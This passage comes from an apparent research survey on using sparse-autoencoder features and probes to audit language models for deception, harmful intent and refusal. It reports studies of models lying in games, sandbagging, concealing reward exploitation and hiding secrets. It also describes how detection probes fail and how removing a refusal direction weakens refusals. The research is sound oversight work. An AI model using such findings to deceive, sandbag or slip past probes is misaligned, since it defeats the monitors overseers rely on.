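| Highest probe alignment | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Ablating the features most aligned with the probe changed the probe's margin three times as much as ablating the shared set did, but flipped half as many answers. The size of the edit doesn't explain the smaller number of flips, because ablating the aligned features removed 13.9 percent of the activation's length, compared with 5.7 percent for the shared set.

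The gradient ranking may have given a weak result because its scores had almost no correlation with how strongly features fired (0.07). The top of the list could therefore include features like C in the invented example, which have a steep slope but little or no activity, and ablating an inactive feature has no effect.

Relevant features can also be far down a list, as the shared set shows. The two rankings had only 12 features in common in their top 100s, so finding 16 required going beyond rank 100. At least 14 of the 16 were outside the top 16 in at least one ranking. An auditor who used one ranking and stopped at 16 would probably have missed many of them.

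Activation strength made the largest difference. The activation-aware set was chosen with the same probe as the alignment ranking and without gradients, but ablating it flipped nearly three times as many answers. Only 3 of its 16 features were among the 16 most aligned with the probe. Removing the probe's entire direction from the activation flipped 18.1 percent of answers, only slightly more than ablating the activation-aware set. The two interventions may work differently, however, because ablating a feature also removes any part of it outside the probe's direction.

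None of these interventions made the model more honest. In one test with the shared set, 86 of 90 flips went from True to False, and accuracy fell from 40 to 33 percent. The ablated features had been pushing the model towards "True" regardless of the facts. The share of answers that changed also varied by subject, from 24 percent for Spanish–English translation to none for classes of animals. Removing the full probe direction left about 82 percent of answers the same, so the model could still reach most of its answers without that direction.

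A ranking by probe alignment also depends on which probe the auditor trains, and probes that are almost equally accurate can give very different lists of top features. Tiwari and colleagues trained a second type of truth probe with different penalties on large weights. Its accuracy on the training data stayed between 98 and 100 percent, but the overlap between its 30 highest-weighted features and those of the unpenalised version fell from about 23 to 18 to 4 as the penalty grew.

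The study covers one layer of one model, and most of its evidence comes from one task. The gap between sets was narrower when Tiwari and colleagues ranked features on half the data and tested them on the other half. In that test, shared features flipped 12.2 percent of answers, and features that ranked high only on the probe's list flipped 8.5 percent. They also tried a probe for code written to game its tests, but most of that probe's signal was in the reconstruction error, which a ranking of features doesn't cover.

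### When lower-ranked features push the other way

To test whether a longer list is a safe way to make up for a poor ranking, Tiwari and colleagues ablated more and more of the shared features in order of importance.

| Shared features ablated | Answers flipped | Average margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 2.28 |
| 96 | 31% | 0.10 |
| 126 | 10% | 1.87 |

Ablating the first 96 features almost eliminated the model's average preference for "True". Ablating another 30 restored most of it, and answers that had flipped reverted. The model gave confident answers throughout, so general damage to its output doesn't explain the reversal. On balance, the last 30 features had been pushing towards "False", so removing them cancelled much of the effect of removing the first 96.

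Both rankings use absolute values, so they can mix features that support an answer with features that oppose it. An auditor who ablated all 126 features together would see fewer flips than the 13 percent produced by ablating the top 16 alone in the same series of tests, and might conclude that the other 110 hardly mattered.

Tiwari and colleagues interpret the reversal as evidence that the behavioural effect is concentrated near the top of the ranking, but their figures better fit the view that the lowest-ranked features had the larger net effect per feature. Ablating the top 96 features moved the average margin by 2.18, or about 0.02 per feature, while ablating the last 30 moved it back by 1.77, or about 0.06 per feature. The comparison is rough, because effects may also cancel within the top 96, and the last 30 were removed from an activation that had already changed a lot. But it shows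 that a low rank among these features didn't mean a small effect.

The same problem appears in a milder form in steering. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, steered Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B with the top 100 to 1,500 features, ranked by four scores based on the features' activity. The tasks were reducing toxic language, changing sentiment, and choosing between conflicting sources of knowledge. As they added features, success generally rose quickly, then levelled off or fell. They suggest that features that helped little or not at all, or did harm, eventually outweighed the useful ones.

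### Replacing half the list at random

A strict ranking does not always pick the best features for steering. Liu and colleagues kept the top 50 features in Gemma-2-2B and drew another 50 at random from those ranked roughly 51 to 150. They repeated this 32 times, and some of the partly random sets steered better than the strict top 100.

This proves that the top 100 wasn't the best possible set, but it doesn't show that random selection is a good strategy, because with 32 attempts some sets would probably do better by luck. A separate test on toxic language combined a core of high-ranked features with random ones, and success was lower than with the ordinary top-k list under all four scores. Under the score based on mean activation, for example, it fell from 68.57 to 66.97 percent. Using ten times as many features also did worse than the ordinary list under every score.

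Liu and colleagues attribute the missed features to feature splitting, in which an SAE represents one general concept with several similar features. Some of these may fire strongly and rank high, while others rank low despite being about as useful for steering. They found that the directions of most low-ranked features had little similarity to a probe's direction, but a few were very similar.

They used this observation to improve the lists. For each high-ranked feature, they added others with similar directions from slightly lower in the ranking, with less weight. On toxic language, this raised success with Llama-2-7B from 80.8 to 85.3 percent under the mean-activation score. Most other gains were one or two points, and on the larger Gemma-3-12B one of the twelve comparisons got slightly worse. So relevant features do fall below the cutoff, but in these tests leaving them out usually made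 little difference.

### Two shortlists with nothing in common

In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) looked for features that predict when a model will answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly. They compared two rules for selecting these features, using two small Gemma 3 models and eight sets of questions.

Their own rule kept features that predicted errors across several datasets, unless their activity depended heavily on superficial details such as the letter of the correct option, the wording of the prompt, the order of the answers or the topic. From these they took two shortlists of 300, one for ordinary parts of the prompt and one for the text of particular answers. The other rule, adapted from HalluSAE, an existing method for detecting false statements, selected 711 features, none of which were on either shortlist.

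The complete lack of overlap mostly reflects one exclusion rule. Of the 711 features, 679 failed the test for superficial details in every setting where the HalluSAE rule had selected them, which left at most 32 that could have been on both lists. The result still shows how much such a rule can matter, since the HalluSAE features predicted errors well and an auditor using the stricter rule would never have seen them.

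Neither the HalluSAE features nor those shortlisted by Nourbakhsh and colleagues reliably decided whether an answer was right. The researchers edited one feature at a time at the final token of the prompt. Editing a HalluSAE feature changed the margin between the correct answer and its strongest rival by 1.76 on average, compared with 0.15 for a shortlisted feature and 0.24 for a random one. But editing HalluSAE features corrected wrong answers in only 5 of 3,650 trials, which was not detectably more often than with the other two groups.

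When the edits covered the question or the answer options, editing features from the stricter shortlist corrected 0.189 percent of wrong answers, compared with 0.058 percent for random features. That difference is probably real, but it is far too small to identify what causes the errors. Each edit changed only one feature, so the results don't show whether editing a group of features from either list would have corrected more.

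### Poor measures or too few of them?

Two explanations fit these results. Decisive features may rank low only because auditors use poor measures, in which case a better measure would bring them to the top. Or any single ranking may place some of them low, whatever measure it uses.

There is good evidence that the answer depends heavily on the measure used to rank features. Attribution did better than activation differences in both of OpenAI's cases. In the truth-probe experiment, taking activation strength into account nearly tripled the number of answers flipped by 16 features. Guo and colleagues tested which measure ranked the feature with the strongest steering effect first, among candidates that an activation-based method had already selected. Across 28 cases in four models, attribution did so in 16, the activation-based score in 3 and the probe's coefficient in 1.

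Attribution still put the wrong feature first in the other 12 cases. Its estimates were close to exact for small steering steps and usually had the right sign when the step matched a feature's largest natural strength. At five times that strength, the estimates were badly wrong for most features because the slope had changed. On Gemma-2-2B, sets chosen by the activation-based method had somewhat larger average effects than sets chosen by attribution. None of these tasks involved deception or refusal.

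*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) reports a less favourable result for attribution. Xie and Al-Moubayed trained probes to detect positive and negative film reviews from SAE features of GPT-2 small, then ranked the features with three attribution methods. With a nonlinear probe, the methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the size of the features' steering effects at only about 0.20 to 0.28. The rankings had no significant correlation with the direction of those effects. Agreement between two attribution methods is therefore weak evidence that either has found the features that cause the outcome.

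This result conflicts less with that of Guo and colleagues than it seems to, because the two studies attributed different quantities. Guo and colleagues used gradients of the model's own output. Xie and Al-Moubayed attributed the probe's score and then measured changes in the language model's output, so a feature that mattered only to the probe would count against the method. Attribution can explain one quantity well, such as the probe's score, and still be a poor guide to another, such as the model's output.

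Another of their tests suggests a limit that better gradients might not remove. When they added a phrase with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence, attribution distinguished the features that had changed from those that hadn't with a score of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence, the score was 0.52. They suggest that the deletion changed many features, each too slightly to detect.

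Combining measures can help. In the truth-probe experiment, the shared features flipped about twice as many answers as the top features of either ranking alone. *From Input to Output* (2026) reports a similar benefit for steering Gemma-2-2B. Choosing features by both what activates them and what they do to the output improved results by 30.5 percent over using only the output score of Arad and colleagues, and by 23.2 percent over no selection. By these figures, selecting by the output score alone did slightly worse than no selection, although it had nearly doubled the steering score in the earlier test on Gemma-2-9B.

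The success of combined rankings doesn't show which explanation is right, because attribution also combines the gradient with activation strength. The most informative test would have ranked features in the truth-probe experiment by attribution to the model's margin. Tiwari and colleagues tested the gradient without activation strength, and activation strength with the probe's direction, but not activation strength with the gradient. If that ranking had matched or beaten the activation-aware set, poor measures would explain most of the problem.

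Even an accurate score for each feature can miss redundancy. If two features carry the same information and the model needs only one, ablating either may do nothing, and a ranking by single ablations would put both near the bottom. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, ranked features in Llama 3.1 8B by their weight in a probe for relations between words. Adding the top features for "is a more general term than" made the probe detect this relation in an additional 69 percent of a set of unrelated word pairs. Removing them from pairs that did have the relation made the probe miss it in only 35 percent. They infer that other features also carried the information.

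The choice of measure therefore explains much, but not all, of the problem. Attribution to the model's own output is the best-supported of the four measures for finding causes, and an auditor who uses it is less likely to leave out a decisive feature. It can still miss redundant features, features that cancel one another, and large groups of features with small individual effects. Diera and Scherp found that such groups can extend far down a list. In Pythia-70M and GPT-2, the top 256 features had less than 90 percent of the effect on the probe that the top 327 had.

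## Are deception and harmful intent held in a few features or spread over many?

If hundreds of features share a signal, a short list can't include them all, even if the ranking is accurate. Researchers can study how widely a signal is spread by checking how many SAE features a probe needs to detect it.

### Testing for concentration

The test starts with one set of labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless prompts. Researchers train a dense probe on the activations, then train k-sparse probes on the same examples with larger and larger k. They usually choose the k features whose average strength differs most between the two classes, and then fit a weight vᵢ for each one and a constant c:

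**score = c + Σ vᵢfᵢ, summed over the k chosen features**

The usual measure of success is AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value well below that means the probe tends to score negative examples above positive ones.

If a single feature matches the dense probe, the signal is concentrated. If the AUROC climbs slowly as k grows, the signal is probably spread out. If it levels off below the dense probe no matter how many features are added, the SAE has probably lost some of the signal. The researchers then repeat the comparison on shifted data (examples of the same concept from a different source), because a probe can do well on familiar data by picking up something that merely accompanies the concept, such as punctuation.

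A probe that uses only a small number of features, k, can score well even when the information is spread over many. Suppose that 100 independent, normally distributed features each differ by half a standard deviation between honest and deceptive answers. A probe that uses k of them has an AUROC of Φ(0.5√k/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Features used (k) | AUROC |
|---|---|
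| 1 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.9998 |

The score is close to its maximum at k = 20, but each of the other 80 features carries as much information as each of the first 20. An auditor who listed only 20 features would have a good detector but would miss most of the features that carry the signal.

A gap between the sparse and dense probes is also ambiguous. The dense probe may be adding up many faint features, using a concept that the dictionary lacks, or combining concepts that the model never treats as a unit. Neither probe can show whether the model uses the information; the truth-probe experiment needed ablations to establish that.

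### Harmful intent in user prompts

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of this kind on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The probes had to detect whether a user wanted something harmful, whether or not the model refused. The researchers expected sparse probes to work better on data that differed from their training data, because a probe that uses few features is less able to learn accidental patterns.

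They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts, validated them on 1,014 and used another 3,850 as shifted data. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks (text designed to get round a model's refusals) to harmful prompts. They also put harmful-looking text inside harmless requests, such as a request to count the words in that text. The shifted data came from different collections of prompts, with jailbreaks and harmless requests that the probes hadn't seen in training.

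The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the shifted data. Probes on a single feature couldn't fit even the training data. Sparse probes with five or more features came close to the dense probe on familiar prompts, and those with about 20 fitted the training data. On shifted data, the sparse probes did distinctly worse, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

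One possible cause of the gap between the SAEs and the dense probe was that the SAEs' training text contained no conversations written by the model. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap, and adding the probe's own prompts to that data made no significant further difference. A shortage of relevant training text therefore seems to explain only part of the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activation, which uses every active feature instead of only k. On familiar data, these probes lost at most 0.0024 of AUROC compared with the dense probe. On shifted data, they lost 0.048 with the original SAEs and 0.039 with the fine-tuned ones. The losses on shifted data are large relative to the dense probe's error. The dense probe ranked a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about one pair in 1,000, while the probes on reconstructions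 did so in about one pair in 20 with the original SAEs and one in 25 with the fine-tuned ones.

Part of the signal may therefore be in the reconstruction error, which other researchers have probed directly. Alternatively, a probe trained on reconstructions may have learned a different pattern that transfers less well, even though the reconstructions still contained the better one. The tiny losses on familiar data are compatible with either explanation.

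The researchers offer several explanations for the sparse probes' failure and suspect a mixture:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would need many features. It may also be a vague category that depends on the labellers' values, although the dense probe would then be unlikely to transfer so well.
- The concept may be simple, but the SAE may have learned its components badly.
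- Some of the components may be missing from the dictionary, so that the probe has to approximate them with other features.
- The SAE may represent accidental patterns as clearly as real ones, which would give a sparse probe no reason to prefer the real ones.

Only the first explanation implies that the model itself spreads harmful intent over many concepts. The others attribute the result to the SAE or to the way the probe selects its features. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

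The comparison was also slightly unfair to SAEs. By inspecting the most useful SAE features, the researchers noticed that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, which they might not have found without the SAE. They removed this and other accidental differences from the data, which probably helped the dense probe to transfer.

Probes can also detect harmful prompts almost perfectly without predicting equally well what the model will do with them. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.99 for detecting harmful input to Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.81 for predicting the model's behaviour. For Gemma-3-12B, the figures are 1.00 and 0.76. These figures are optimistic because each comes from the best of three types of probe, chosen on the evaluation data.

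### More tasks and newer autoencoders

Harmful intent may not be an unusually bad case for SAEs, since SAE probes had no overall advantage across a wide range of tasks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried 113 yes-or-no tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another. They trained probes with 16 and 128 SAE features on Gemma-2-9B and compared them with five kinds of probe on the raw activations. For each task, they picked whichever method did best on validation data, as a practitioner would. They chose an SAE probe for 14 tasks, and including SAE probes among the options slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes also had no overall advantage when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or some labels were wrong.

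SAE probes also tended to do worse than dense ones on eight shifted datasets, and here the researchers could investigate why. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single feature, labelled as firing on mentions of living rooms, had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 when they translated the prompts into French. The feature didn't fire on the French phrase at all, so it detected the English expression rather than the idea of a living room.

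The researchers also tested whether accidental patterns caused the drop in performance. They had a language model rank eight features by relevance to the task, then removed the least relevant ones. On two of three tasks, this raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the shift had lowered it. In these cases, the bigger problem was that relevant features were too narrow. A feature for harmful requests could also fail this way when someone words a request differently, although the experiment didn't test that.

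Using few features can also be an advantage when some labels are wrong. In a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, a panel of language models judged about a quarter of the labels to be wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, a single feature for ungrammatical text was more accurate than a 128-feature probe or a dense probe, both trained on the faulty labels. This could matter for lie detection, because deception labels are often uncertain.

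Better SAEs haven't clearly closed the gap. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs, from the original ReLU version to Matryoshka SAEs, and found a slight improvement over time that wasn't statistically significant. Their tasks have since become a standard benchmark, which *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes as less noisy than an older five-task version. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) tested two more recent models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, using 200 to 2,000 SAE features to predict whether an AI agent needs a tool and how risky its next action is. Probes on raw activations predicted both better in each model. These tasks didn't involve deception, but they show that a sparse probe can do worse than a probe on raw activations even with hundreds of features.

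A high k-sparse score can also be misleading. For *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs in which some components stayed at or close to their random starting values. In one version, every feature kept a random direction throughout training. These SAEs scored 0.69 on a standard sparse-probing test, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. A good sparse probe is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has isolated the concept.

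The dense probe is also an imperfect reference point, because it and an SAE probe can agree and both be wrong. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) considers a model that stores more concepts than its activations have dimensions. Two different combinations of concepts can then produce the same activation, and a linear probe can't give them different scores. Such a probe can work on familiar combinations and fail on new ones. In a small artificial example, an SAE also failed, but a slower method recovered all the concepts by searching for the best sparse combination separately for each activation.

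### Silent deception features

Auditing would be easier if a feature labelled "deception" fired whenever a model lied. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game based on *Secret Hitler*, in which players hide which side they are on. Each model joined a made-up game in the sixth round as the secret leader of one side. The other players demanded to know its allegiance, and lying gave it the best chance of winning. All 38 models lied at least once.

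The researchers then checked features with relevant automatic labels in an SAE for a Gemma model. Features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation", among others, were inactive in most of the lies. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions fired reliably. In Llama 3.3 70B, they steered more than 100 features with deception-related labels up and down, but the model went on lying about its role. The steering tool itself worked, since steering a feature for bananas could stop the model mentioning them.

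This is what we would expect if deception were spread over many features, since no single feature would have much effect. But the labels may be wrong, as DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge. A feature labeled from stories about betrayal may not fire when the model itself is deceiving someone. The game's prompt also told the model to play ruthlessly and care only about winning, so the model may have represented its false claim as a legitimate move. The samples were small, with 2 to 30 trials per model, and the researchers call their findings preliminary.

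A second experiment did not rely on the labels. Its 149 prompts gave a simulated trader the chance to use inside information. The researchers sorted a Llama model's responses by whether the model made the trade, found a trade without making it, or refused. When they plotted the responses by their overall pattern of SAE features, trades and refusals formed visibly separate groups.

They present this as evidence that the features together contain information that isn't in their labels. It is weaker evidence about lying than the game is, because making an illegal trade isn't the same as deceiving someone. The features that differed most between the groups had labels such as "Securities market regulation" and "Financial trading transactions". These differences may reflect how the prompts were worded or how much of each response was about trading. They also judged the separation from plots rather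 than by testing how well a classifier sorts new responses. Even so, an auditor who read only the top-ranked labels would have seen topics in finance rather than a decision to break the rules.

### Small clusters and many directions

*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (Lim, Leow and Chia, 2026) found deception concentrated in far fewer features. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it learns to predict the output of a layer's neuron block from the block's input. This lets researchers trace how features in one layer influence features in later ones. The study gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, 100 prompts that contained a secret word and told it to keep the word hidden. A user then asked for the word, and the answer counted as deceptive if the model withheld the word.

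The researchers traced connections from words such as "hidden" and "confidential" to the model's output and collected features related to secrecy, concealment and negation. They kept a feature only if steering it could flip an answer. This left 112 features, and the ten most common each appeared in 55 to 95 percent of the prompts. Two of the ten, labelled "Obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality", had by far the most connections to the others.

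| Features steered | Withheld → revealed, steering down | Revealed → withheld, steering up |
|---|---|---|
| Ten most common | 100% | 21% |
| Two central features | 100% | 17.3% |
| Other pairs from the ten (average) | 45.8% | 3.7% |

This is good evidence that two features can control whether the model keeps a secret in this setting, but it doesn't show that the other features contain little information about secrecy. To steer a feature down, the researchers subtracted five times its original strength. This left it at minus four times that strength rather than at zero, so the model may have responded to an artificial push in the opposite direction. Steering the ten features up also made the model reveal the word in half the cases where it had been withholding it, the reverse of the intended effect. The search for features began with words about secrecy, so it was unlikely to find a mechanism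 unrelated to them.

The behaviour is also at most a narrow form of deception, because the model was following an explicit instruction to keep a secret, and withholding a password doesn't require a false statement. Lim and colleagues tested one model with one set of transcoders and one steering strength.

More evidence for concentration comes from models told to lie. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, had Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B judge factual statements under honest, neutral and dishonest instructions. Honest and neutral instructions activated similar SAE features, while dishonest ones activated clearly different features, especially in the early and middle layers. The researchers describe the features that consistently flipped as a compact "honesty subspace". However, they found these features by comparing average activation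 strengths, which doesn't show whether the features influence the model's answers. Only the dishonest prompt contained the words "dishonest" and "deceptive", so some of the features may also have been responding to the instruction rather than to the lie.

Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion by removing one direction at a time. They had Qwen models of different sizes argue for right and wrong answers to exam questions, and trained a probe to tell the two kinds of argument apart. They then removed the probe's direction w, scaled to length one, from every activation:

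**h′ = h − (w·h)w**

Next they trained a new probe on what was left and repeated the procedure until probes did no better than chance. This took about 20 rounds for a 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 for the largest model, which has 14 billion parameters.

So removing one direction, or even ten, leaves plenty of information for a new probe to find. But these counts aren't the number of features that represent deception. Suppose the two kinds of argument differ on average by a single vector δ. A probe's direction w usually isn't exactly parallel to δ, because training also favors directions with less irrelevant variation. Removing w leaves a difference of δ − (w·δ)w, which the next probe can use. Even a signal along a single line can therefore survive several rounds of removal. Arguments for wrong answers may also differ from honest ones in style or confidence, and each difference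 could add directions.

The two sets of results can both be true. A model may need only a couple of features to switch a behaviour on or off, while many directions carry information about it. So when an auditor finds a feature that controls a behaviour, the rest of the activation may still be informative. If the auditor instead finds many directions that predict the behaviour, the model may not need all of them.

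### Does an SAE keep the deception signal?

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, compared probes on SAE features with probes on raw activations from the same layer of Gemma-2-27B. They trained the probes on 1,000 examples that included fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them on four other kinds of lie. In these, the model tries to convince a user of something false about itself, such as that it is human; denies knowing a user's gender; gives a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question on a hazardous subject; or denies knowing how to do something related to a hazardous subject.

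The table also gives an upper bound. To estimate it, the researchers asked the model whether its last response had been deceptive, filled in "No" as its answer, and trained a new probe on half of each test set.

| Test set | Raw, transferred | SAE, transferred | Raw, upper bound | SAE, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying knowledge of gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
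| Wrong answers on hazardous topics | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The transferred scores are similar, but they are weak evidence about SAEs because both kinds of probe mostly failed. Two probes at chance level score about the same however much information the SAE has lost. The upper bounds are more informative because the probes had a signal to detect. In that setting, probes on SAE features scored within 0.03 of probes on raw activations, so for these lies the SAE seems to have preserved most of the signal that a linear probe can use.

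This doesn't show that a few features hold the signal, because the SAE probes could use all 131,072 features in the dictionary. It also doesn't contradict the DeepMind result. In that study, the SAE's losses were negligible on familiar data and appeared only on shifted data, where the dense probe still worked. Moustafa and colleagues had no comparable case, because both probes failed when the kind of lie changed.

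### Losing a signal by averaging

A model produces an activation at every token, but most of these studies gave each response a single score. The simplest way to do this is to average the activations over tokens. If a concept changes the activation by δ at m of T tokens, the average changes by (m/T)δ. A 50-token lie in a 1,000-token conversation therefore changes the average by 5 percent of δ. The rest of the conversation also varies between examples, which makes this smaller change harder to detect.

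A preliminary experiment by an independent researcher illustrates how the choice of text to average over can affect the result. It used a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to exploit flaws in the scoring of its answers and to hide that it was doing so. The researcher compared 3,573 pairs of responses in which the model either concealed or admitted this aim. When averaged over the response alone, 43 of about 65,000 SAE features differed significantly, but the difference disappeared when the averages covered the whole conversation. The experiment covers one layer of one model and includes no ablations, and some of the features seem to reflect stock phrases such as "As an AI language model". It is therefore better evidence about the effect of averaging than about how models conceal things.

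The order of the steps also matters, because the encoder cutoff applies to the average if an auditor averages the activations before running the SAE. If a feature scores 10 at one token and zero at 49 others, and the threshold is 1, the SAE would show it firing strongly once when run on each token separately. The feature's score on the average is only 0.2, so the SAE would give it a strength of zero there.

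Keeping each feature's highest strength across the tokens avoids this dilution. In tests on 60 datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues found that it raised the share of tasks on which SAE probes beat dense ones from 2.2 to 19.6 percent. But the dense probes in that comparison used only the last token. When the researchers also included dense probes that learn which tokens to focus on, the share fell to 8.7 percent, so part of the SAE probes' apparent advantage had come from using the whole text.

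The best choice of tokens depends on where the model represents the relevant information. In the harmful-intent study, taking the maximum over tokens was only slightly better than using the token that ends the user's turn, probably because that token already carried the relevant information. There may be no such token for a lie in one sentence of a long answer.

### Different kinds of deception

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) give reasons to doubt that deception is one concept with one set of features to count, as assumed so far. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect whether the model had received an honest or a dishonest instruction. The two instructions in each pair were followed by the same factual statement. They wrote dishonest instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, evasion, concealment and white lies, and tested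 the probes on ten other datasets.

| Probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Generic honest/dishonest instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe for all datasets | 0.721 |
| Best type-specific probe for each dataset | 0.797 |

The choice of instructions explained about 71 percent of the variation in probe performance, compared with less than 3 percent for the choice of layer. Matching the probe to the type of deception helped much more on some datasets than on others. On a dataset of simple instructed lies, the generic probe already scored 0.984. On a dataset in which models lied under pressure about facts they knew, the generic probe scored 0.374 and a probe trained on dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697.

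The figure of 0.797 is too optimistic as a forecast, because the researchers chose each dataset's best probe after seeing the results, and the best of many probes is partly lucky. Two further checks showed that the probes do specialise, though incompletely. When the researchers chose the best probe on half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half in 45 percent of cases, compared with about 6 percent by chance. On newly generated examples of each kind of deception, the matching probe was among the top three for 8 of the 16 kinds and beat the generic probe for 12.

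Among the probes for the 16 kinds of deception, those for evasion, exaggeration, forgery, trickery, false alarms and white lies gave very similar scores, while the one for counterfeiting scored differently. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the model has fewer than 16 directions for the intent to deceive. Yet probes trained directly on each of the ten datasets scored at least 0.993 on nine of them, so nearly every kind of deception was easy to read from the activations once the researchers had labelled examples.

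Some kinds of deception may even point in opposite directions. When Moustafa and colleagues tested their probes on a Mistral model that denied having hazardous knowledge, standard linear probes had an AUROC of 0.13 to 0.14, meaning they usually gave honest answers higher deception scores than lies. Training on a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations didn't help, and was not the best option on any test set. An auditor who relied on a single "deception score" from such a probe could confidently mistake this kind of lie for honesty.

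Different kinds of deception may still share a small common core. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked for one in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained probes on role-played deception and tested them on a simulated trader's reports and on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. They used principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them, rather than SAE features. They searched the top 100 from the training data for the subset that transferred best.

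| Components used | Trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Full activation | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Chosen from their descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Best subset found | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The best subsets contained about 15 components for trading reports and 14 for sandbagging. Choosing components by their variance or by their weight in the original probe gave different subsets, which transferred much less well. The original probe relied mainly on components specific to role-play, so an auditor who listed its most heavily weighted components would have missed much of what the different kinds of deception had in common.

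Finding the best subsets required labelled examples of the lies the probe was meant to detect, which an auditor looking for an unknown form of deception wouldn't have. To choose subsets without these examples, Yoo and Skapars had a language model describe each component and judge whether it was likely to generalise. This recovered 78 percent of the possible improvement on trading reports but only 25 percent on sandbagging. Each component may also combine many SAE features, so a signal captured by 15 components could still be spread over far more features in an auditor's list.

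## Does refusal depend on single features or on how features combine?

Refusal looks simpler than deception. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that one direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether the model refuses. Removing this direction made models refuse fewer harmful instructions, and amplifying it made them refuse even harmless ones. An auditor might therefore expect to find the direction in one feature or a handful.

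### One direction can be a sum of many features

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, tested whether a single direction covers every kind of refusal. They collected prompts for eleven kinds, including requests for help with crimes, requests for professional advice, tasks the model can't perform, questions too incomplete to answer, and harmless requests that the model wrongly declines. They computed a separate refusal direction for each kind by comparing its prompts with benign ones.

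The directions differed considerably. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of them (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to 0. Refusals on safety or policy grounds resembled one another more than they resembled refusals caused by missing abilities or information.

Yet amplifying any of the eleven directions had much the same effect: the model refused more prompts, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly changed the wording of the refusals. A direction derived from questions that treat the model as human made it stress that it wasn't human, and one derived from incomplete questions made it express confusion. Part of this similarity is a ceiling effect. At the strength reported for Gemma, every direction produced refusals on at least 92 percent of both harmful and harmless prompts, which leaves little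 room for differences. But at weaker strengths, the directions still followed the same trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones.

Removing the safety direction separated the kinds of refusal more clearly. Models still refused roughly 30 to 50 percent of the requests in the categories unrelated to safety, so those refusals must depend partly on something other than that direction.

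The SAE equation shows how a single direction can coexist with many features. If we average it over refused prompts and over answered prompts and subtract, the bias cancels and the refusal direction r becomes

**r = Σ (mean fᵢ when refused − mean fᵢ when answered) dᵢ + (mean e when refused − mean e when answered)**

Every feature whose average strength differs between the two sets adds its own direction to the sum. The sum is one vector in activation space whether it has one large term or a thousand small ones, so an auditor can't infer from "one direction" how many dictionary features are needed to describe the difference.

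The equation also shows how different refusal directions can share features. Suppose two directions have a common part of length c and each also has its own part of length s, with all three parts at right angles to each other. Their cosine similarity is then c²/(c² + s²). When c and s are equal, this is 0.5, which is in the middle of the range Joad and colleagues measured.

Their SAE results are consistent with this. They ranked features by how much more often each fired on refused harmful prompts than on answered benign ones. A small core of high-ranked features recurred across the eleven kinds, while a longer tail of features appeared in only one or a few kinds and matched particular topics or styles. A weighted sum of the top-ranked features for each kind had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.97 with that kind's direction. A dictionary trained on unsuitable text can do much worse, as the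 web-text SAE described earlier did. An auditor who looked at only a short list of top-ranked features would probably see the core but miss the features that distinguish a legal disclaimer from a moral objection.

### One feature can start a refusal

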